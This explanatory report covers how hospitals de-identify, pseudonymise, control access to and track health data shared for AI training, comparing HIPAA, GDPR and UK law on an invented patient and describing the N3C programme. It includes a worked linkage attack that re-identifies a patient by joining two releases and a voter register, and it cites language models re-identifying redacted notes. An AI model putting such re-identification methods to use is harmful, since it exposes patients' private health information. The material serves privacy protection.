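# Provenance, anonymisation and access control when institutions share health data for AI

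## How hospital data reach AI developers

Hospitals, biobanks and national health services hold scans, laboratory results, prescriptions and clinical notes on millions of people. They collect most of these data to treat patients, but researchers and companies also want them to build artificial intelligence (AI) models that, for example, read chest X-rays or estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Institutions that agree to share the data protect and track them in different ways. Each has to decide how far to alter the data so that nobody can recognise the patients, and anonymisation is the strongest form of such alteration. It also has to decide who may use the data and on what terms, which is called access control. Afterwards it may need to show the data's provenance, meaning where they came from and what people did to them.

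### Why one hospital is not enough

A model trained on one hospital's data learns from examples that reflect that hospital's patients, scanners and record-keeping. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two research classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. One classifier flagged 42% of the NIH X-rays that showed oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, but only one of the 121 from Stanford (0.8%).

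The classifier could still tell sick lungs from healthy ones fairly well. It gives every X-ray a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. Researchers usually measure the scores by AUROC, the chance that a random X-ray with the finding scores higher than a random one without it. Averaged over the shared findings, AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and it rose in Hanoi. The threshold, which the team had set on NIH data, did not transfer. A hospital could probably fix much of that with some labelled scans of its own, so the result gives more direct support for collecting data from each place where a model will run than for building one giant pool.

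AI models sometimes perform worse at hospitals that did not supply their training data. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, a review of models for detecting a tear in the body's main artery, cites one whose AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.67 at an outside hospital and recovered only to 0.74 after tuning on local data. Training on data from several hospitals from the start may work better. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review of six studies, every model did worse at outside sites, but one fell only from 92.3% to 91.1% accuracy, and the reviewers suggest that good training data from many centres limited the drop. Six studies are thin evidence, but developers have another reason to want data from many hospitals, since any one hospital may see only a few patients with a rare disease.

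### The path of one scan and its report

*Improving the Performance of Radiology Report De-identification with Large-Scale Training* (Prakash, Attias and colleagues, 2025) includes an invented radiology report that can stand in for a real one. In it, Jane Smith, aged 62, medical record number 772394, comes to Riverside General Hospital on 22 April 2022 with a persistent cough, and a scan shows infiltrates (patchy shadows) in both lungs.

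In a real hospital, a radiographer would take the images and store them in the picture archive (PACS), where each file has a header with the patient's details. A radiologist would write the report, which goes into a separate record system. Riverside is the custodian, which means it holds the data and decides on requests to use them. Jane Smith's name and record number are direct identifiers, because each points to her by itself. Her age, the hospital and the date are quasi-identifiers, which may identify her when combined, because few 62-year-olds had a chest scan at Riverside that day.

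Research staff then copy the scan out of the clinical archive. This is difficult because such archives run close to capacity. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, bulk downloads for research had measurably slowed clinical work. *Secondary use of radiological imaging data* (Smith, Ramadass and colleagues, 2025) describes the remedy, a router that sends a duplicate of every new CT, MRI and PET scan, with the patient's name still in it, to a separate research archive.

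The next step is de-identification, which is any process that removes or alters identifying items, regardless of how much risk remains. At La Fe hospital in Valencia, which contributes to EUCAIM, a European platform for cancer images, authorised staff do this on a restricted machine. They replace the patient's name and number with codes, delete header fields that might identify someone, discard screenshots, and visually check any images that software has derived from other images (Penadés Blasco, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues, 2025, *How the First Medical Imaging Cancer Atlas EUCAIM Was Populated*).

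Replacing patients' names with codes is pseudonymisation as long as someone keeps the means to link the codes back to people. For example, Jane Smith becomes P-0417, and whoever holds the key matching codes to names can identify her. Custodians have a reason to keep the key, since they may need to trace a scan to its source. *Technical specification of a framework for the collection of clinical images* (2025) describes a design that stores the key, encrypted, on a research server at the hospital. In Valencia, the hospital's IT service keeps the key only temporarily. EUCAIM's software then processes the files again and gives each patient a new code without retaining a link, and the platform treats the result as anonymised.

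Anonymisation means altering data until nobody can identify the people in it by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A table that shows only how many patients in their sixties had infiltrates, with hundreds of people in each cell, would normally qualify. A coded scan with an exact age, a date and a rare diagnosis might not. American, European and British privacy laws set different thresholds. Researchers also use the terms loosely. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, a hospital team in Kunming describes its reports as de-identified but also mentions a linkage file that connects them to the original records, which makes them pseudonymised.

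The written report needs different treatment because names can appear anywhere in free text. Prakash and colleagues trained a language model to find identifiers, and a second program replaces them with invented ones. For example, Jane Smith, 62, of Riverside becomes Laura Johnson, 59, of Bayview Medical Center. If the software misses a real name, a reader cannot easily tell it from the invented ones around it.

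The software that removes identifiers from reports misses some of them. It scored 0.996 out of 1 overall on test reports from Stanford, but about nine tenths of the identifiers in those reports were dates and ID numbers, which are easy to spot. It caught only 79% of the word fragments that belonged to patients' names. For scans, Vanderbilt's standard tool leaves about 2% of identifiers behind, and an extra filter reduces that to about 1%. Staff check every image by eye only when the data go to outside investigators or are shared under a formal agreement.

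Re-identification means linking de-identified data back to the person they describe, which can be done without a name. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022), staff at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had to remove phrases such as "this senator" when preparing clinical notes for outside users. Mayo also required each record to plausibly fit any one of ten people in the database.

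Someone must then approve the use. At EUCAIM, an access committee requires a data protection declaration, ethics approval or a documented exemption, and the signature of someone with legal power to bind the hospital. At Mayo, a task force reviews requests and reports to the board of governors. At Vanderbilt, approval comes before de-identification. An ethics board rules first, and staff de-identify the scans only after a request comes in, because what needs to be removed varies by study.

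The next step after approval is access control, the rules and mechanisms that determine who may do what with which data, for which purpose and until when. A rule might allow a named team to read Riverside's chest scans for a pneumonia project until 31 December. Software can enforce such rules if staff write them in a formal language such as XACML. A data use agreement puts the terms into a contract with the recipient institution. It might forbid the institution to combine the scans with other data about the same patients.

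In the last step, training, the developer's engineers feed the scan to the model and use the finding in the report as the correct answer, in this case "infiltrates, no effusion". They compare the model's output with that answer, adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) and repeat the process over thousands or millions of scans. This produces a file of weights that can be used at other hospitals and in other products long after the engineers' access to the scans has expired.

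### Three ways to share

Between approval and training, the data either move to the developer or stay with the custodian. In the oldest arrangement, the custodian sends the developer a copy. This costs the custodian little and is convenient for the developer, who can combine the copy with any other data on the same computers. The drawback, according to Tamuhla, Lulamba and colleagues (2023) in *Multiple modes of data sharing can facilitate secondary use*, is that the custodian has no oversight of what happens to the data afterwards.

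A secure research environment, also called a trusted research environment or secure data environment, is a controlled computer system in which approved researchers analyse data without taking them away. Before a file leaves, staff or software inspect it for patient-level data in a step called the output check, or airlock. A checker would release a table of average ages but stop a spreadsheet with one row per patient. In Mayo's secure research environment, outside companies work on a de-identified copy of the data inside Mayo's own section of Google's cloud, which Google cannot open without Mayo's key. The companies leave with a finished algorithm or analysis. Mayo's staff call this federated learning, but secure research environment is the better name because the companies come to the data in one place. Tamuhla and colleagues warn that such systems are expensive to build and run.

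Federated learning, in the strict sense, trains one model across several institutions while the patient data stay where they are. A coordinator sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own scans and sends back only the changed weights. The coordinator averages the changes into a new version and repeats the process, often for many rounds. If Riverside took part, Jane Smith's scan would never leave the building, though it would slightly influence the weights the hospital sent out.

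| Arrangement | Where the data sit | What the custodian can see | What the custodian can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies sent out | On the recipient's computers | Whatever the recipient reports | The contract, and whether to send more |
| Secure research environment | In a system that the custodian or its operator runs | Log-ins, queries and requests to export | Every account and every export |
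| Federated learning | On each custodian's own servers | Jobs on its own servers and the updates that leave them | Which data a job may read, and whether the next round runs |

A hospital can share data in more than one way. La Fe had prepared 10,892 imaging studies for EUCAIM, 5,546 for transfer to a central store and 5,346 for a federated node, where the data remain under the institution's control.

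Data that stay at the hospitals can still be inconsistent. INCISIVE, another European cancer-image project, stored its data at the participating hospitals and gave all of them the same collection guidelines. Tsave, Kosvyra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Dimensional Framework for Data Quality Assurance in Cancer Imaging Repositories*, nevertheless found missing clinical information and inconsistent formats.

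### The Five Safes

Many custodians use the Five Safes to assess requests. Staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics developed this framework in the early 2000s for researchers' access to confidential statistics. It breaks the decision into five questions. A company might, for example, ask for Riverside's chest scans to train a pneumonia detector.

- Safe projects: is a pneumonia detector a proper use of these patients' data?
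- Safe people: do the company's engineers have the training, and the legal obligations, to handle the scans responsibly?
- Safe data: how easily could someone recognise Jane Smith in the files as they now stand?
- Safe settings: where will the engineers work, and could they copy the files elsewhere?
- Safe outputs: could the finished model, or a table in a publication, reveal anything about one patient?

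A stricter answer to one question can allow a looser answer to another. A custodian may leave exact dates in the data if the engineers work in a locked-down environment, but remove them before sending out a copy. Once it sends a copy, it loses most of its control over settings and outputs and has to rely on the other three questions. The framework sets no minimum standard for any question, so two careful hospitals can assess the same request and reach opposite decisions.

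### Where institutions part ways

The first problem is that institutions alter data differently and give access to different people. The Kunming team deleted every patient's age and examination date. In *Decoding the hallmarks of GLP-1RA weight-loss super-responders*, a study of American health records, the researchers kept ages but grouped everyone aged 89 and over, and moved each patient's dates back by a random 1 to 31 days. Each choice may suit its own study, but a developer who pooled the two datasets could not compare patients by age, and could measure the time between a patient's examinations only in the American data.

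Data-sharing practices vary even under the same laws and funding. In *Stances toward data governance*, Gubser, Schulte-Althoff and colleagues (2026) followed four German projects that built repositories of nursing data for AI under one funding programme and the same laws. One project used records without patients' consent under a legal exemption for research, and generated artificial patient records from anonymised ones. Another asked patients for broad consent and planned to share pseudonymised data with outsiders who passed a formal review. This approach kept more detail in each record, but few patients were able and willing to sign, so the data represented the hospital's patients less well.

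The second problem is that the institutions have no shared record of what each of them did with the data. Most keep audit logs, which list events in a system, such as user 4471 downloading 300 files at 14:02 on 3 March. A provenance record is a structured account of where data came from, what was done to them, by whom and under what authority. For the same 300 files, it would show that they came from Riverside's picture archive, that research staff de-identified them on 1 March with a particular version of a particular tool, and that the access committee approved them for the pneumonia project. An audit log can supply some of this information but cannot replace a provenance record, because it covers only one system and does not include the reasons for events. W3C, which sets web standards, publishes a general model for provenance records called PROV, but hospitals would still have to agree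 on what to put in them.

Without such a record, accountability is hard to achieve. Accountability means that an identified party must answer for a use of data, that others can check its account, and that consequences can follow. If a developer leaked Jane Smith's scan, Riverside would need to be able to name the developer, test its explanation against evidence and cut off its access. It can be unclear who is responsible even before anything leaks. When the team on the first of the German projects wanted to publish its artificial records, a member of the open-data team called the risk of re-identification "extremely low" but would not give a final verdict. Departments passed the decision around "like a hot potato" until it reached the project's leader, who held the data back.

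## One patient record under American, European and British privacy law

When the German nursing project wanted to publish its artificial records, nobody would say definitively whether they were safe. The law makes this hard to judge, partly because the legal test differs between countries. In the United States, a hospital can remove the items on a set list. In the EU and the UK, it has to judge whether anyone could still identify the patient. The same file can therefore be exempt from privacy law in the United States but covered by it in the EU.

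This section uses an invented patient record to compare the three bodies of law. Margaret Hale, aged 91, went into hospital on 3 March 2025 and went home on 19 March. Her doctors diagnosed Whipple's disease, a rare bacterial infection that usually starts in the gut. The record holds her name, her date of birth (12 June 1933), her record number, the postal code of a town of about 2,000 people, and a note: "Retired head of the town's primary school. Her daughter, a nurse on this ward, noticed the weight loss. Seen by Dr Osei." The example places the hospital first in Vermont, then in Portugal, then in Wales. In each case, the hospital wants to send the record to a company that trains diagnostic models.

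### Vermont: a list, an expert or a contract

In Vermont the main law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Its Privacy Rule restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with health information that identifies a patient. The restrictions end once the hospital de-identifies the information by one of two methods.

The simpler method, Safe Harbor, lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove. The current wording is in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The hospital must remove Mrs Hale's name, her record number and all parts of her dates except the year, so it can report that she was admitted in 2025 but not that it was in March. Ages over 89 go into a single category of 90 or older. Her year of birth would reveal her age, so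 the hospital would have to replace it with something like "on or before 1935".

A hospital may keep the first three digits of a patient's postal code (ZIP code) only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Her code begins with 059, one of 17 prefixes that fell short in the 2000 census, according to guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The hospital changes those digits to 000. "Vermont" can stay because the list covers only areas smaller than a state.

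Safe Harbor applies to free text as well as labelled fields. If the note named the daughter, the hospital would have to delete her name, because the list covers relatives. Dr Osei's name can stay, because the list does not cover staff. The school post is harder to judge. The list ends with a catch-all for any other unique characteristic, and HHS gives "current President of State University" as an example. A retired primary school head in Vermont is much less distinctive than that, and two careful hospitals could decide differently.

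The diagnosis also stays, although it may be the most revealing item left. Safe Harbor's one safeguard for such cases is that the hospital must not have "actual knowledge" that the remaining data could identify the patient. HHS gives the example of a woman who was in the news for giving birth to an unusually large number of babies at once. If the hospital knew that the local paper had written about Mrs Hale's illness, it could not leave the diagnosis in and still rely on Safe Harbor. Knowing that researchers have published ways to re-identify patients does not count as actual knowledge, because HHS wanted to keep Safe Harbor simple.

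Once the hospital has met the de-identification standard, HIPAA no longer covers the file. The hospital needs no data use agreement, and the company may pass the file on. HHS accepts a remaining risk of identification that it describes as very small but not zero.

The other method, Expert Determination, requires someone with suitable statistical knowledge to judge the risk of identification instead of applying the list. They must conclude, and document, that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is very small, even if the data is combined with other available information. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small" and requires no particular qualification. Some experts put an expiry date on their certificates because computing power and public data change.

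An expert typically looks for three things an attacker would need: a record that stands out, another source that attaches names to the same details, and a way to join the two. Mrs Hale's laboratory results may be unlike anyone else's, but few outsiders could look them up alongside her name. Her age, sex and address are easier to match because voter registers hold them. HHS cites estimates that year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. The price of the register also matters. HHS notes that North Carolina's was free and Wisconsin's cost over $15,000, so the same data could be riskier in North Carolina.

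For Mrs Hale's record, one expert might keep "March 2025" and generalise the diagnosis to "rare intestinal infection", while another might keep the diagnosis and drop the place. Both could be right for their own recipient, which is a strength of the method, but the company receives files that different experts have altered in different ways.

If the company needs the exact dates, the hospital can send a limited data set. It omits 16 direct identifiers, such as names and record numbers, but keeps the town, the full ZIP code, the dates and the age of 91. The 16 identifiers do not include a general category for unique characteristics, so the school post could stay, subject to HIPAA's rule that hospitals share no more than the purpose requires. The data remain protected health information, and the hospital may share them only for research, public health or health care operations.

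The recipient of a limited data set must sign a data use agreement that states who may use the data and for what. The recipient must also promise not to identify or contact patients, to report any use outside the agreement, and to bind its agents to the same terms. If the hospital learns of a pattern of serious breaches and cannot stop them, it must stop sharing data and report the problem to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Of the American routes, this one comes closest to accountability, because the recipient is named and the hospital has a duty to act. A hospital that uses Safe Harbor may ask for a similar agreement, but HIPAA does not require one.

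### De-identified data as a national security matter

Since 8 April 2025, American hospitals have had to check another rule before sending patient data abroad. The Justice Department wrote it to keep large collections of Americans' data away from six "countries of concern": China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), covers health data on more than 10,000 US persons, even if the data are anonymised or encrypted. The threshold for human genomic data is 100 people.

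One record is far below these thresholds, but the company will want many. Suppose Mrs Hale's Safe Harbor record is in a file covering 12,000 patients. HIPAA no longer applies to the file, yet the hospital may not sell or license it to a firm based in Shanghai. It may license the file to an independent firm in Toronto if the contract forbids resale to the six countries or to the people and companies the rule ties to them. If a Shanghai firm owns half of the Toronto firm, the ban applies to the Toronto firm too. Splitting the file would not avoid the ban, because the hospital has to add up what it sends to the same recipient over 12 months.

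Payment can determine whether American researchers may share bulk genetic data with colleagues in a country of concern. In the Justice Department's examples, an American who exchanges such data with a co-author there without payment has not made a prohibited sale, but one whose grant from a university there requires the same sharing has. Federally funded research may be exempt, according to the University of Washington's *Exempt Data Transactions*, but the National Institutes of Health bars institutions in those countries from its controlled-access repositories even when an exemption applies.

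Licensing a finished model may also count as a prohibited sale under the rule if the model can reproduce its training data, according to a law firm's summary for hospitals, Healthcare Law Insights' *Department of Justice Bulk Sensitive Personal Data Transfer Rule* (2026). Civil penalties can reach $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. A hospital that does not count the patients whose data it has sent to each recipient, on the grounds that the data are de-identified, would struggle to show that it complied.

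### Portugal: who could identify her, and with what

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It has no list of identifiers to remove, so the Portuguese hospital must consider all the means that it or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify Mrs Hale, including singling her out. The hospital weighs objective factors such as the cost and time needed and the available technology. If nobody could reasonably identify her, the data are anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

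The Safe Harbor version might well fail this test, because it would describe a woman of 90 or older with Whipple's disease, admitted in 2025, and there may be only one such woman in Portugal. To call the record anonymous, a hospital would probably have to widen the age band, make the diagnosis less specific and remove the note.

Pseudonymisation is the more common choice. The hospital keeps the key and sends Mrs Hale's coded record to the company. For years lawyers disagreed about whether such a record is still personal data when held by a company without the key. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, addressed the question on 4 September 2025 in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*.

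The case arose after the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a decision about compensation. It passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code that only the SRB could link to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, reprimanded the SRB for not telling the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data.

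The EDPS argued that coded data are personal for everyone as long as a key exists somewhere. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, supported the EDPS and warned that any other reading would let institutions share or publish pseudonymised data without restriction. The judges held instead that coded data may be non-personal for a recipient that can neither undo the protection nor identify people in other ways, such as cross-checking with other information. Identification does not count as reasonably likely if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate effort, so that the real risk is insignificant.

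To address the worry about evasion, the judges held that if the recipient passes the data to someone who can identify the people, the data are personal for that transfer and for whatever the new holder does with them. The SRB still lost on the original complaint. An institution's duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when it collects the data, so the court judged identifiability at that moment and from the institution's point of view. It set aside the lower court's ruling, which had favoured the SRB, and sent the case back.

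The judgment interprets the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but courts read that regulation in line with the GDPR, so hospitals can draw on the judgment. Mrs Hale's coded record is still personal data for the Portuguese hospital, because the hospital has the key. If the hospital already expects to share her data when it collects them, it must tell her about the company at that point. Whether the record is personal data for the company depends on what else it contains. If it includes her exact age, town and school post, an employee could probably find her with a search engine, even without the key. If those details are removed, the record might not be personal data for the company, but it could become personal again if the company sold it to an insurer that holds claims for the same hospital stay.

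So a file's legal status can change as it moves, even if its contents stay the same. An institution that receives a file marked "anonymous" needs to know which holders it was judged anonymous for, and against what other data.

### An attempt to rewrite the definition

On 19 November 2025, two months after the judgment, the European Commission proposed adding a similar idea to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Mateiciuc (2026), in *Redefining 'Personal Data' in the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, describes the change as an attempt to codify a relative, entity-specific approach to identifiability. Each organisation would ask whether it could identify the person by its own means.

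The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026. According to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes*, they argued that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and go beyond the court's case law. They also objected to letting the Commission decide, through implementing acts, what counts as personal data after pseudonymisation.

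Ten days later the Cypriot presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate, circulated a draft without the new definition. France and Poland welcomed the deletion, though Poland remained open to a solution that left the definition alone, according to member states' comments in Table.Media's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). A further compromise text of 21 May also left out the new definition. The proposal was still before the Council on 11 June 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Unless lawmakers restore the new definition, hospitals will have to work from the existing one and the SRB judgment. For a careful hospital, that may not differ much in practice from the Commission's wording, since what each recipient can do already matters under the judgment. The difference is probably larger for companies that want to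 rely on not having a key themselves and ignore what others might later do with the data.

Regulators' guidance does not settle the matter either. A 2014 opinion on anonymisation by the EDPB's predecessor assesses a dataset by whether anyone could single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer something about that person. It treats row-level data as personal for every holder while the original institution keeps the raw data, as hospitals nearly always do. The EDPB's draft guidelines on pseudonymisation, from January 2025, treat coded data as personal even when someone else holds the key. Both documents predate the judgment, and neither is consistent with it as written. The European Health Data Space, the EU's new law on reusing health data, adds access permits but does not replace the GDPR's definition of personal data.

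### Wales: could a determined stranger find her?

The UK kept the GDPR in domestic law when it left the EU, so the Welsh hospital starts from nearly the same definition. EU court rulings made since then do not bind British courts. In its March 2025 guidance on anonymisation, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, also accepts that a file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

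The ICO's motivated-intruder test is a practical check in which the hospital imagines someone who has no prior knowledge of the patient but wants to identify her. This person is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who might know more. The hospital does not normally have to assume that the intruder has specialist hacking skills or would commit burglary. If the intruder would probably identify the patient, the data are not anonymous.

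The intruder might identify Mrs Hale from the coded copy of her record in an afternoon, because a small town has few retired heads of its primary school and a local news page may have reported her ninetieth birthday. The intruder would probably give up if the copy described a woman of 80 or older, somewhere in the UK, who had a rare intestinal infection between 2024 and 2026. The test's result depends on what an ordinary person can do at the time, so a copy that passed in 2020 may fail now that anyone can ask an AI agent to search the web for hours.

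British law adds a deterrent that HIPAA lacks. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a criminal offence, with some defences, to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the responsible organisation. The Welsh hospital can also share the coded record as personal data for research. The ICO's *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), updated on 18 November 2026, explains that scientific research can now include commercial and privately funded work. Training a diagnostic model could qualify if the safeguards are in place.

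The table shows which parts of Mrs Hale's record could remain. The American columns follow the lists in HIPAA. The other two columns show plausible decisions, since neither the GDPR nor the ICO prescribes which fields to keep. The duty to share no more than necessary might require further cuts to the coded copy.

| Item in the record | Safe Harbor (US) | Limited data set (US) | Coded copy (EU or UK) | Anonymous copy (EU or UK) |
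|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, record number | No; an unrelated code may replace them | No | Code only; hospital has the key | No |
| Age 91 | "90 or older" | Yes | Yes | "80 or older" |
| 3–19 March 2025 | "2025" | Yes | Yes | "2024–2026" |
| Postal code | "000", plus the state | Yes | Yes | Country only |
| Whipple's disease | Yes, unless the hospital knows it would identify her | Yes | Yes | "Rare intestinal infection" |
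| Note | Yes, without listed identifiers; school post doubtful | Yes, without listed identifiers | Yes, without names | No |
| Legal status | Outside HIPAA; bulk-data rule may apply | Protected; agreement compulsory | Personal for the hospital; for the company, it depends | Outside data protection law |

A developer who combined the four versions would find the exact age in two of them, "90 or older" in a third and "80 or older" in the other, and could not tell from the files alone which rule had produced each version.

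### Two groups of ten that leave one person

The anonymous copy hides Mrs Hale among other people, and k-anonymity measures how well. A release is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 other records in it. With k = 10, anyone who knows a patient's age, sex and area can narrow the release to no fewer than ten rows. Hospitals usually reach the target by generalising values (an age of 91 becomes 85–94) and suppressing values that still stand out. HHS sets no universal value for k, but Mayo required each record to fit ten people.

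The measure is known not to protect a diagnosis shared by all ten people in a group, because an attacker can learn it without knowing which row belongs to whom. Another gap appears when two institutions publish data separately.

Suppose Mrs Hale goes to a different Vermont hospital for follow-up in May 2025, while she is still 91. Both hospitals decide to publish data, and each hires an expert who requires groups of at least ten. Hospital A studies local patterns of disease, so it keeps the full ZIP code and reports age in ten-year bands. Hospital B studies ageing, so it keeps exact age and reports only the region. Both keep the diagnosis, because the data would be of little use without it.

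In A's release, Mrs Hale is one of ten women aged 85–94 in her ZIP code. In B's, she is one of ten women aged 91 in northern Vermont. An attacker who has both files notices that Whipple's disease occurs once in each group. The disease is so rare that the two rows almost certainly describe the same woman, so the attacker joins them. The attacker now has an exact age from B and a ZIP code from A, and looks for matching women in the voter register, which lists names, ages and addresses.

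| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Joined row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 85–94 | 91 | 91 |
| Area | Her ZIP code | Northern Vermont | Her ZIP code |
| Rows in her group | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Matching women in the voter register | 24 | 60 | 1 |

In the invented figures, A is the set of women who fit the first release and B is the set who fit the second. Each hospital made sure that its own set was large. But the attacker needs only the overlap, A ∩ B, which may be a single patient however large A and B are.

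If hospital B had used A's age bands, the joined row would still fit 24 women. If either hospital had replaced "Whipple's disease" with "infection", the attacker could not have told which rows to join. Some pooled databases randomly change dates, but that would have made no difference here because the attack used no dates.

HHS guidance covers part of this problem. It describes almost the same pair of files, one with fine geography and coarse ages and the other the reverse, and tells an expert who prepares both to make sure that nobody can merge them. It also expects experts to consider other public datasets. This works when one expert prepares both files, or when the second hospital finds the first one's release. But Hospital A published first, so it could not check its release against B's. It could have known B's plans only if the two had agreed on their groupings, or at least recorded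 them where the other could look.

### How often re-identification happens

A hypothetical attack shows only that such attacks are possible. There is less measured evidence from clinical data, and much of the recent work concerns free text. Prakash and colleagues found that de-identification software can miss a name, but it is harder to tell whether a note still identifies its patient when the software has worked correctly.

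Morris, Campion and colleagues (2025), in *DIRI*, ran notes from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York through three de-identification tools, then had a language model try to match each redacted note to its patient. The model still re-identified 9% of the notes redacted by the most effective tool, which had masked all the identifiers the researchers were looking for. An outsider would first need a source that names the patients and describes them in enough detail to match, so 9% is not the chance that a stranger could name someone from a leaked note. But the result does mean that removing identifiers leaves a good deal of identifying information in the text.

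Language models also make matching easier. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used them to link pseudonymous online accounts that belonged to the same person. Their best method found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of its proposed matches correct, while the best older method found almost none. The text was not clinical, but a clinical note about a retired head teacher whose daughter is a nurse contains the same sort of incidental detail.

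The usual reply is that few attacks on properly de-identified health data have been demonstrated. The best-known support for this is a 2011 systematic review by Khaled El Emam and colleagues. They found 14 published attacks, which re-identified about a quarter of the records on average. But only two of the 14 were on data de-identified to an existing standard, and only one of those was on health data. It re-identified 0.013% of the records. On this view, the famous cases mostly show what happens when institutions remove only the names, and a hospital that follows the rules has little to fear.

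This seems right for tables of common conditions, because an attacker needs a distinctive record, a source with names and a way to join the two, and for most patients at least one of these is missing. The reply is much weaker for Mrs Hale, because the average risk can be low while the risk is high for the few people whose records stand out. The review is also 15 years old, so it doesn't account for language models that read notes. Published attacks are also a poor measure of how many occur, since anyone who re-identifies patients for money or malice has reason to keep quiet, though some cases do surface, such as the re-identified UK Biobank participant discussed below.

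This gives a custodian a reason to treat parts of its data differently. It could reasonably release a generalised table of common conditions but keep free-text notes and unusual patients' records in a secure research environment, where it can see who looks at them.

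## Pooling records from many US hospitals in the National COVID Cohort Collaborative

The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) holds hospital records on nearly 20 million Americans in a secure research environment. The National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), launched it in April 2020. The United States has no central health service and therefore no central set of records. A patient's history is often spread over several hospitals. NCATS has since renamed the programme the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative and is expanding it to cover other diseases.

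Every contributing hospital signed the same agreement, which removed much of the legal difficulty of pooling. But N3C let hospitals change patients' dates before sending the records, which can cause errors in a model trained on the pooled data.

### One agreement to contribute, another to use

A contributing hospital signs a Data Transfer Agreement with NCATS and then sends a limited data set, the HIPAA category that may keep real dates and full ZIP codes. An institution whose researchers want to use the data signs a separate Data Use Agreement, whether or not it contributes data. The hospital and the researcher's university therefore need no contract with each other. *Data Life Cycle*, a 2023 chapter of N3C's handbook by Hong, Laraway and colleagues, reports 75 contributors and more than 300 institutions with users. Contracts between each contributor and each of those institutions would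 have numbered at least 22,500, while N3C needed about 375.

Sidky (2025), in *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative*, estimated that a sepsis study across six institutions would take 13 months to start by the usual route and five weeks through N3C. Sidky, N3C's technical lead, was recruiting hospitals at the time, so the estimate may overstate the time saved.

Researchers also need approval for each project. According to O'Neil and Deacy's *Getting & Managing Data Access*, the project's lead submits a title and a summary, which N3C publishes, and a private justification for the tier of data requested, out of the three N3C has offered. A Data Access Committee of NIH staff then decides whether to approve the request. Every collaborator files a request too, and approvals lapse after a year.

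| Tier | What it contains | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (Level 1) | Artificial records that mimic some statistical features of the real ones | Nobody now; N3C has withdrawn it |
| De-identified (Level 2) | Three-digit ZIP codes; each patient's dates moved by up to 180 days either way | Researchers at US institutions and approved foreign ones |
| Limited data set (Level 3) | Five-digit ZIP codes for most areas; dates as the hospital sent them | Researchers at US institutions, with a letter from their local ethics board |

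The committee can refuse a request for the limited data set, or grant the de-identified version instead, if the project doesn't need exact dates. A study of whether patients caught COVID during the Delta wave would need them, but a study of whether patients received a drug within 14 days of a positive test could use the de-identified version, because it shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount.

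N3C connects data to each project's own workspace, not to the researcher, so someone who works on two projects with different tiers cannot carry files between them. Only aggregate results may leave, and N3C does not allow tables with counts below 20, according to NCATS's *N3C Getting Restarted Guide* (2026).

Under rules that NCATS presented in 2025, only permanent senior staff may lead a request for data, and they are responsible for the students and postdoctoral researchers on it. An official at their institution must also approve the request. The draft code of conduct in NCATS's *National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C) Community Forum* (July 2026) forbids any attempt to identify a patient or a contributing hospital. Violators lose access immediately, and NCATS may inform their employer.

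N3C meets most of the conditions for accountability because it can name the responsible person, check the logs and cut off access. The penalty is fairly mild, since N3C may later reinstate the person. A contributing hospital must also rely on NCATS to act because it has no agreement of its own with the researcher's university.

### Four formats become one

Many American hospitals had already converted their records to a common data model, an agreed set of tables and codes that lets several institutions run the same analysis. They had not all chosen the same model, so N3C accepts four (OMOP, PCORnet, ACT and TriNetX) and converts everything to OMOP. Of the 11 contributors in *Building a collaborative ecosystem across the IDeA-CTR networks*, five used OMOP, four used TriNetX and two used PCORnet.

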